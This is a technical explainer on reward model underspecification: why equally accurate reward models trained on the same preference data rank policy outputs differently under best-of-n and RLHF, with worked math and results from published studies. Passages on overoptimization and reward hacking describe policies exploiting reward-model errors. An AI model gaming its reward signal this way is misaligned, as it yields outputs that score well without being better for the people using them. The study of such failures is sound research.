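# Why Reward Models That Agree on Preference Data Diverge Under Optimization

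## What is a reward model, and when is it underspecified?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, meant to track how much people would like that response. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and train it further on preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a human rater preferred. They then use the scores to steer another language model, the policy, towards responses that score well. This saves a great deal of human labour, because the reward model can score any number of responses without a rater reading them. But the policy's behaviour then depends on scores for text that may be very different from anything the raters compared.

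Two reward models can predict raters' choices about equally well and still give their highest scores to different answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token (a word or fragment of a word) in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had trained two of the ten models, one Gemma-based and one Llama-based, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

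That pair is not perfectly matched, since the models have 2 and 3 billion parameters and ranked 31st and 19th in January 2025 on RewardBench, a public leaderboard of reward models. For a tighter comparison, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of one size on the same set of summary comparisons, varying only the random seeds, which determine things like the network's initial weights. Accuracy on unseen comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of these models scored the same 16 candidate summaries, they ranked the same one first only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% of the time if they shared one. Chance would give about 6%, so the models had learned something in common, but they also differed considerably in ways the accuracy figure does not capture.

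### From comparisons to a score

A preference record consists of a prompt x, the response the rater preferred, y⁺, and the response the rater turned down, y⁻. It contains no number. To get from such records to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that response 2 beats response 1 the logistic function of their score difference:

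P(y₂ beats y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of two points 88%, and a lead of three 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the choices the raters made become as probable as possible, which means maximizing

J(r) = the average, over the preference data, of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

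The slope of this objective with respect to the score difference is 1 − σ(difference). The slope is 0.5 for a tied pair and about 0.05 for a pair that the model already orders correctly by three points, so pairs that the model gets wrong or scores almost equally have the most influence on training.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the score of every response to one prompt (a prompt offset) doesn't change its value. The formula also includes only responses that are in the data. The objective doesn't directly constrain the score of any other response, which depends on how the network generalizes.

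Developers test a reward model on comparisons set aside from training. Its held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, defines pairwise accuracy in this way and also uses a stricter measure, best-of-N accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the preferred response outranks all the alternatives.

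Held-out accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks two responses in the right order, but not how far apart it scores them. It is also an average, so two models can have the same accuracy while making different errors. If each model errs on 29% of comparisons and their errors never coincide, they disagree on 58% of the test set. In practice errors overlap, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that they do. The larger limitation is that the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Accuracy on them is good evidence of how a model will perform on similar responses, but optimization produces responses of a different kind.

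### Two uses of the score

As *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes, developers use reward models at many stages of language-model training: to filter training data, to score a policy's attempts during reinforcement learning, and to choose among finished answers.

Best-of-n is the simpler. The policy samples n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay as they were, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, in effect a new policy. Researchers measure how far it has moved with the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from the new policy π, where π₀ is the starting policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the divergence is at most

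log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to about 3.2 nats at n = 64.

The expression is derived by giving each response a rank u, the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n. The calculation treats the responses as a continuum, in which no response turns up twice. Many papers used the expression as an exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved, in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Its divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is close to exact when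 n is not too large and every response is very improbable, which tends to be true of long responses.

The formula does not depend on which reward model did the scoring. Two reward models used at n = 64 therefore move the policy about equally far from its start, but the resulting policies can differ.

The other use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which changes the policy's weights. It trains the policy to maximize

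the average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Developers commonly optimize this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the exact solution, each response's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ). So if one response scores one point higher than another, its odds over the other are multiplied by e^(1/λ) relative to the starting policy. That factor is about 7 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Eisenstein and colleagues used values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 for summarization. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but a one-point quirk in a reward model can still determine what a policy writes.

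Best-of-n depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, while RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every possible response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, so even perfect accuracy over all responses, not just a test set, would leave the size of the gaps unspecified.

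Either method can lead to overoptimization, the point at which a higher score from the reward model no longer means better outputs by an independent measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a synthetic setting because human labels would have cost too much. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score approximately follows d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under RLHF, where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β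 the gold score is lower than the initial policy's.

Part of the loss comes from selecting on noise. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better in true quality, because high scores partly reflect lucky errors. This kind of noise slows the gains but cannot reverse them. Gao and colleagues saw reversals, and concluded that the errors must either be distributed differently or have other causes as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes performance that can plateau or degrade beyond a certain KL budget, and fits a new law to proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

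A falling gold score shows that the proxy scored the policy's responses incorrectly, but not whether a second proxy, trained the same way on the same labels, would have done so too.

### Underspecification and structural failure

The term "underspecified" comes from outside the study of reward models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and nothing that favours one of them. In machine learning, incidental details such as the random seed determine which model is returned. The difference matters if the models behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues found that they often did,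 using stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records.

They distinguish this from structural failure, a better-known problem in which the training data themselves favour the wrong feature. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink did predict the label, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out images. But the ink is absent in a clinic where the model is used before a doctor has judged the lesion. Retraining with a new seed does not help, because every model that does well on the test has learned to use the ink. Identically trained models should therefore share a structural failure, whereas under underspecification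 they differ because the data fit both the right solution and several wrong ones.

Both faults have counterparts in preference data. If hurried raters tended to pick the longer of two summaries regardless of quality, any reward model that predicted their choices well would have to score length highly, and so would a retrained one. If nearly every response in the data were plain prose, the comparisons would provide little information about how to score verse. Two training runs could then produce models with the same held-out accuracy, one scoring verse highly and the other scoring it poorly, and nobody would notice until a policy began to write verse. A real reward model can have both faults at once. Disagreement among retrained models is a sign of underspecification, but agreement does not show that the models are sound, because a structural failure also produces agreement.

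Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on one dataset with identical settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer to a question about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, since each model can add its own offset to all its scores for a prompt. An offset cannot change a ranking, however, so it does not explain the changed ranking of the 16 summaries.

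D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification for a fixed model design and fixed training data, which covers a change of seed but not, strictly, a change from Gemma to Llama. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that changing the seed produces idiosyncratic variation, whereas the base model's family has a systematic effect that recurs across model sizes and versions. A developer who checks only held-out accuracy faces much the same problem in both cases, because a tie on that measure gives no reason to choose one seed or base model over another.

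In 2023, a group including D'Amour, Heller and Jacob Eisenstein, who had all worked on the 2020 paper, applied the idea to reward models. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant et al., 2023), presented at a NeurIPS workshop on distribution shift, reported that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could score a policy's outputs very differently, and that even best-of-n favours outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree. It also reported that a simple ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, can help. The workshop paper grew into *Helping or Herding?*, whose subtitle is more cautious about ensembles, which "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" (the policy's exploitation of errors in the reward model).

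## What do preference comparisons leave undetermined?

Under ideal conditions, comparisons determine almost everything about a reward. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters exactly, that they compare every possible pair of responses to every prompt, and that they judge each pair an unlimited number of times. The share of judgments in favour of y₂ over y₁ then converges to its true probability p, and inverting the logistic function gives the score difference:

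r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) = log(p / (1 − p))

If raters prefer one response to another 73% of the time, its score is one point higher. If we set the score of one response to a prompt to zero, these gaps determine the scores of all the others. Two reward models that fit such data perfectly can therefore differ only by a constant added to all the scores for a prompt, which can vary from prompt to prompt.

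*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for agents that act over many steps, where raters compare whole sequences of actions. Unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every sequence the agent can produce, up to one constant. One constant is enough because these raters can also compare sequences with different starting points. Raters of language models normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant.

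Comparisons show the size of the gap between two rewards only if raters sometimes make mistakes. A rater who never erred would choose the better response whether it was ahead by 0.1 points or 10, so their choices would show only the order of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones, because how often raters choose the worse response depends on the size of the gap. The gap can be inferred from this error rate only if the rate follows the assumed formula.

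Real raters may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If most of them prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) showed that training then aims for the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted choice probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when preferences did follow the formula.

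Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe a different problem in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Users often write the prompts whose responses they rate. Medical experts, for example, may ask about niche subjects and also prefer answers full of jargon, so the data don't show what other people asking the same questions would want. Both problems are structural failures, so differences between identically trained models must instead come from gaps in what raters compared and from limited data.

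### The prompt offset

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt, because an offset C(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels in every comparison.

The offset C(x) is harmless in best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the responses to one prompt. It is also harmless in RLHF. In the exact solution, it multiplies the weight of every response by e^(C(x)/λ), and this common factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

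The offset does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every training example that scores above 2. It can also matter when someone combines scores from several reward models. Suppose model 1 gives response A 3 points and response B 1 point, while model 2 gives A 0 points and B 2 points. Taking the lower of the two scores gives A 0 and B 1, so B wins. Adding 10 points to both of model 2's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lower scores are then 3 and 1, so A wins. Averaging avoids this problem because the offsets shift the average scores of A and B by the same amount.

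Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the undetermined constant by adding a small penalty to training, proportional to the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻). Adding a constant C to both scores changes their sum by 2C, so the penalty pushes the constant towards a value that makes the scores sum to roughly zero. This sets a common convention for all the models but adds no information about what people prefer. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, don't need this penalty.

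An effect of the prompt cancels when two responses are compared only if it adds the same amount to every response's reward. Some effects don't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose best level is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so the type of task changes which response is better.

### Features that never differ within a pair

The same cancellation can affect a feature of the response. Take a reward model with the score

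Score = 2c + w·f

where c is correctness, from 0 to 1, and f measures how heavily formatted the response is, with 0 as a typical amount. Suppose that in every training pair the two responses have the same f. One pair might have correctness 1.0 and 0.6, and f = 2 for both. The score difference is (2 + 2w) − (1.2 + 2w) = 0.8, and the predicted chance that the more correct response wins is 69%, whatever the value of w. Models with w = 0, w = 1 and w = −1 therefore have identical likelihood on the training data. They also have identical accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, because f cancels there too.

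Now let a policy produce three candidates that differ in formatting:

| Candidate | c | f | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | **4** | −2 |
| C | 0.8 | −2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | **3.6** |

The model with w = 0 selects A, the fully correct answer. The model with w = 1 selects B, which is half right and heavily formatted, and the model with w = −1 selects C. The choice changes from A to B when w rises above 1/3, and from A to C when w falls below −0.2. With λ = 0.5, RLHF using the w = 1 model multiplies the odds of B over A by about 55 relative to the starting policy, while RLHF using the w = −1 model divides them by about 3,000.

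Comparisons can contain no information about w even when the data include formatted text. If half the pairs consist of two heavily formatted answers and the other half of two plain ones, no rater ever chooses between a formatted answer and a plain one. Such pairs are likely when both responses come from the same language model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention tone as an example. Work-related prompts tend to produce formal answers, so both responses in a pair would usually be formal.

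Something other than the comparisons has to set w. For one pair, the slope of the training objective with respect to w is (1 − σ(difference)) · (f⁺ − f⁻), where f⁺ and f⁻ are the values for the preferred and the rejected response. This slope is zero for every pair because f⁺ = f⁻, so gradient descent leaves w at its initial value. If the developer also uses weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, w shrinks regardless of what raters prefer. A deep network has no separate weight for formatting, so training on correctness can also change how it treats formatting. The resulting treatment depends on the seed and on what the network learned in pretraining.

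A feature's weight can also be undetermined when the feature differs within pairs, if another feature always differs along with it. Suppose that whenever one response scores higher on feature c, it scores higher on feature f by the same amount. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, so a model with a weight of 2 on c and 0 on f fits exactly as well as one with 0 on c and 2 on f.

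D'Amour and colleagues describe the same situation in a simple epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that combination. Parameter pairs that fit the early counts equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. In their simulation, the pair that training returned depended on the initial value of D.

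### Responses outside the range of the comparisons

In the formatting example, the score is linear, so knowing w would determine the score of every response. Real reward models are not linear. Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one. Beyond 300 words, one network's score might keep rising with each word, a second's might level off, and a third's might fall. All three networks can agree on every pair in the data and still score a 1,000-word answer very differently.

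Pukdee and colleagues show that when a Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' preferences, perfect training recovers the choice probability for essentially every pair that the data-collection process can produce, but guarantees nothing about other pairs.

*ResponseRank* (2025) summarizes an older result about a fixed list of items, such as players in a tournament. Comparisons identify the items' scores up to a single constant if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, each pair has its own constant, and the data can't show whether A is better than C.

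Preference data determine much less if each response counts as a separate item. Most prompt-response pairs are unique, so the comparison graph splits into many small, disconnected pieces. If a response appears in only one comparison and wins it, raising its score always increases the likelihood, so no finite score maximizes it. Training gives usable scores only because the network represents different texts with shared features, so a comparison between two responses also affects the scores of similar ones.

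Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give two conditions under which preference comparisons are enough to evaluate an unseen response. The features must capture everything that affects the reward, and every combination of features must have some chance of appearing in the data. A policy can break the second condition, known as positivity, by writing in a new way. D'Amour and colleagues also describe underspecification as a lack of positivity.

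According to Skalse and colleagues, the values a learned reward assigns in situations very different from those in training depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. In a reward model, much of that bias comes from pretraining, and randomness in training can also contribute. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Two such networks with different random weights had indistinguishable errors on familiar inputs, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, could triple it while leaving the other's almost unchanged. Policy optimization is somewhat similar, since it favours responses that one particular reward model overrates.

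### Features that vary little within pairs

When a feature differs between the compared responses, but not widely, the comparisons determine its weight only loosely. How loosely can be calculated for a linear reward model, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of features and θ a list of weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study this model in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In a language model, φ would be the output of the network without its last layer, and θ would be a new last layer trained on the comparisons.

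Let dᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and let pᵢ be the probability that the first response wins, which is σ(θ·dᵢ). The curvature of the log-likelihood shows how sharply the data penalize a wrong θ. For one comparison it is −pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢ′, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. Dropping the minus sign and averaging over the data gives the information matrix:

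S = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢ′

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the same quantity to decide which comparisons are worth collecting. With N comparisons, the total information is N·S. Zhu and colleagues show that when N is large, the estimated weights are approximately normally distributed around the true ones, with covariance S⁻¹/N.

Now let v be the policy's feature shift, the average features of its responses after optimization minus the average before. The reward model's estimate of how much the policy has improved is the estimated θ times v, and the variance of that estimate is

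v′S⁻¹v / N

The features enter S only through differences within pairs. For a single feature, let s² be the average squared difference within a pair, and suppose raters are close to evenly split, so that p(1 − p) is about 0.25. The variance becomes

v² / (0.25 · N · s²)

With 10,000 comparisons, s² = 1 and a policy shift of v = 3, the variance is 0.0036 and the standard error is 0.06 points. If s² is 0.01 instead, the variance is 0.36 and the standard error is 0.6 points. It would take a million such comparisons to bring the standard error back to 0.06. The variance grows without limit as s² approaches zero, the case where the feature never differs within a pair.

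Held-out accuracy is unlikely to reveal this uncertainty. With s² = 0.01, the standard error of the weight is 0.2, and the feature typically differs by 0.1 within a test pair. An error of 0.2 in the weight therefore changes the pair's predicted score gap by 0.02, which would move a predicted preference probability of 50% to only 50.5%. The same error changes the score of the policy's shifted responses by 0.6.

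Correlation between features has a similar effect. Suppose longer answers in the data are usually more correct, with a correlation of 0.99 between the within-pair differences in length and correctness. If a policy's answers become longer without becoming more correct, the variance of the estimated reward change is about 50 times what it would be if the two differences were uncorrelated. If the answers become longer and more correct together, the estimate is about as certain as the data allow. The uncertainty therefore depends on the direction the policy moves in, so a single figure for reward model quality can't capture it.

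The formula describes how much the estimate would vary across fresh samples of comparisons, not across seeds. If S is invertible, the likelihood of a linear model has at most one peak, and training that runs to completion reaches it from any starting point. But training usually stops earlier, and it makes slow progress where the likelihood is nearly flat. After 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, almost none of the initial difference in weights between two seeds remains when s² = 1, but about 78% remains when s² = 0.01. Optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight can reduce this effect.

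Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case in which nearly all the data are uninformative about the choice that matters. Four responses have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of the first two and a single comparison of the second with the third. The second response is a full point worse than the third but has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fitted model gives a positive weight to a feature that the first two responses share, although the feature's true weight is −1. The policy then chooses one of these two instead of the fourth response, which is the best, and loses at least one point of reward. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, because the additional comparisons are all between the first two responses. A method that penalizes poorly covered responses avoids this failure.

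The linear analysis is only a guide to deep networks. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that does not shrink as the data grow, and they leave open whether it can be removed. Pukdee and colleagues take a more general approach. Their error bound is inversely proportional to a quantity they call connectivity, which compares how much two candidate reward functions differ on the training pairs with how much they differ on the responses of interest, for the worst-case choice of the two functions. In a linear model, connectivity equals the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

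They measured connectivity on four public preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model using 10,000 pairs, then tested the result on prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The margin in the results is the difference between the scores of two responses.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Test accuracy |
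|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, both focused on safety, produced the least accurate models, but connectivity and accuracy were only loosely related. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its smaller margins. With only four datasets, the effect of connectivity can't be separated from that of their other differences, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than people. In the group's simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

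### Accuracy constrains less than likelihood

Accuracy depends only on how a model ranks the responses, so models with equal accuracy can differ even more than models with equal likelihood. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but raises a predicted preference of 73% to 88%, which lowers the likelihood if raters actually split 73 to 27. In RLHF, doubling the scores has the same effect on the policy as halving λ.

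Accuracy is also less informative than the likelihood about individual weights. If the responses in every held-out pair differ by at least 0.25 in correctness and at most 0.1 in formatting, then under the score 2c + w·f, correctness contributes at least 0.5 points to the gap and formatting at most 0.1 times the size of w. Every value of w between −5 and 5 therefore puts every pair in the same order, so all these models have the same accuracy. Using the likelihood, 10,000 comparisons would place w within about 0.4 of its true value if formatting always differs by the full 0.1, independently of correctness, and the correctness gaps are near their minimum. If the true value is zero, even that range includes both values of w at which the choice among candidates A, B and C changes.

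## How far do equally accurate reward models diverge when a policy is optimized?

To measure divergence, researchers use one reward model, called the driving reward model, to select or train a policy. They then score the resulting responses with a second model that played no part in the optimization. They compare the two models' gains, meaning how far each model's score rises above its average for the starting policy. Subtracting this average cancels any prompt offset, so two models that differed only in their offsets would show the same gain.

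### Early measurements

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used RLHF to optimize a policy against the first model and tracked the scores from both, much as one tracks training and test error. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

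The size of that gap is hard to interpret. The two models learned from different comparisons, so some of the gap comes from sampling variation and would shrink with more data. But both started from language models with the same pretraining data, which may have made them unusually alike. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because the two models might fail in the same way on the same responses, which neither score would show.

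Six months later, Gao and colleagues avoided that problem by using a simulated gold score, which was correct by definition. They fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. They chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Policies ended with higher gold scores when the proxy was larger or trained on more data, although proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

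Gao and colleagues also expected two proxies with equal validation loss to be equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this, but most of the points on their graph are averages over several seeds. Two groups of models can lose the same amount of gold score on average while the individual models overrate quite different responses, so the finding is compatible with wide divergence between seeds.

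They found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the best attainable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence in nats. The log M term comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normally distributed rewards lies on average no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The comparisons give no information about any other response, because the argument assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent.

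In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. It implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about a quarter. Once K is well above log M, optimization can still raise the driving model's score but no longer the true reward. Real reward models generalize between similar texts, so the independence assumption is strong and the good fit is somewhat surprising.

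### Twenty-five reward models for each task

None of these experiments isolated the differences between reward models that share their training data and differ only in seed. Eisenstein and colleagues designed *Helping or Herding?* to do this. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in a random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which web text the model saw, since no run completed a full pass through the text collection. The researchers then trained each pretrained model into a reward model five times per task, with a different seed each time, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

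There were three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, it writes a digital assistant's next reply in a conversation, with preference data from Bai and colleagues. In XSum/NLI, it summarizes news articles and is rewarded for staying consistent with the source. The XSum/NLI reward models were trained on labels for single texts, so the results for that task are less relevant to preference comparisons.

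The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The table gives their mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across models.

| Parameters | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

For best-of-n, the policy wrote up to 64 summaries of each TL;DR post, or up to 32 replies in each Helpfulness conversation. One reward model selected the best candidate, and the others in its group scored that candidate too. These are the mean scores for TL;DR with the 3-billion-parameter models:

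| n | Driving model | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 1.309 | 1.245 | 1.159 |
| 4 | 1.780 | 1.663 | 1.513 |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |

All three columns rise throughout, so the selected summaries improved by every measure, but the driving model overstated the improvement relative to the others. At n = 64, its score is 2.2 points above the starting average, while the score from models with other pretraining runs is 1.7 points above. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 2.2-point lead corresponds to winning 90% of comparisons, and a 1.7-point lead to winning 84%.

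Using larger models did not close the gap. At n = 64 on TL;DR, the difference between the first and last columns was 0.28 points for the smallest models, 0.56 for the middle size and 0.53 for the largest. On Helpfulness at n = 32, it was between 0.33 and 0.36 points at every size.

The gap shows that at least one model is wrong, but not that the driving models were worse than the others. The figures are averages in which the models take turns in each role, and whichever model selects a summary will tend to score it higher than the others do. If models A and B rank the same two summaries in opposite orders, at most one of them matches what most raters would prefer, and finding out which takes further evidence, such as new human judgments. The average of the other models' scores can also be wrong, since all of them may overrate the same summary.

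### Why the gap grows with n

The highest scores are partly due to errors that happen to raise them, so a second model with different errors will tend to score the selected response lower. This is true even if the two models agree as well on good responses as on ordinary ones.

Let A be the driving model's score and B another model's score, for responses that the starting policy writes to one prompt. Let a₀ and b₀ be the average scores of those responses. Suppose that B rises with A along a straight line, on average:

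average of B when A = a: b₀ + k(a − a₀)

Best-of-n looks only at A. Whichever response it selects, the expected B score is therefore the value on this line at the selected A score. Averaging over selections gives

gain in B = k × gain in A

for every n. The gap between the two gains is (1 − k) times the driving model's gain, so it grows as n increases even though k stays the same.

The slope k equals the correlation between the two scores multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations, B's over A's. Models trained in the same way should have similar standard deviations on average, so k should roughly equal the correlation. If each score is the sum of a shared part and an independent part specific to that model, k is the fraction of A's variance that comes from the shared part. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula for a proxy and a gold score, with true quality as the shared part.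 With two reward models, the shared part can also include errors that both models make.

Eisenstein and colleagues do not report k, but simple arithmetic on their mean scores gives an estimate. For the 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models at n = 64, the driving model gains 2.881 − 0.673 = 2.208 points, while models from other pretraining runs gain 2.349 − 0.673 = 1.676 points. The fraction is 0.76. At n = 2 the gains are 0.636 and 0.486 points, and the fraction is again 0.76. The same calculation for the other sizes and for Helpfulness gives these fractions, where the largest n is 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness:

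| Task and parameters | Same pretraining run, n = 2 | Same run, largest n | Other runs, n = 2 | Other runs, largest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
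| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The fractions hardly change as n grows. They fall slightly in most rows, which suggests that the models agree a little less about the highest-scoring responses than about ordinary ones. But even in the row where the fraction fell most, keeping it at its n = 2 value would still have produced about 85% of the final gap. The gap in these experiments therefore grows mainly because selection becomes stronger.

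How often the models rank responses in the same order provides a check on this estimate. If two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, they put a random pair of responses in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often two 3-billion-parameter TL;DR reward models gave the higher score to the same one of two summaries. Models from different pretraining runs agreed 78% of the time, and models from the same run agreed 86% of the time. A correlation of 0.76 gives the first rate, and a correlation of 0.90 gives the second.

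With 16 candidates, agreement on the best summary falls to the 40% and 57% reported earlier, and with 64 it falls to 26% and 43%, against less than 2% by chance. This decline can occur even if the models agree no less about the top candidates, because the best few scores get closer together as candidates are added, and a small difference between models is then enough to change which candidate comes first. For jointly normal scores with any correlation below one, the probability of agreeing on the top choice approaches zero as the number of candidates grows. Still, with 64 candidates, replacing the reward model with an equally accurate one from another pretraining run would change the selected summary about three times out of four.

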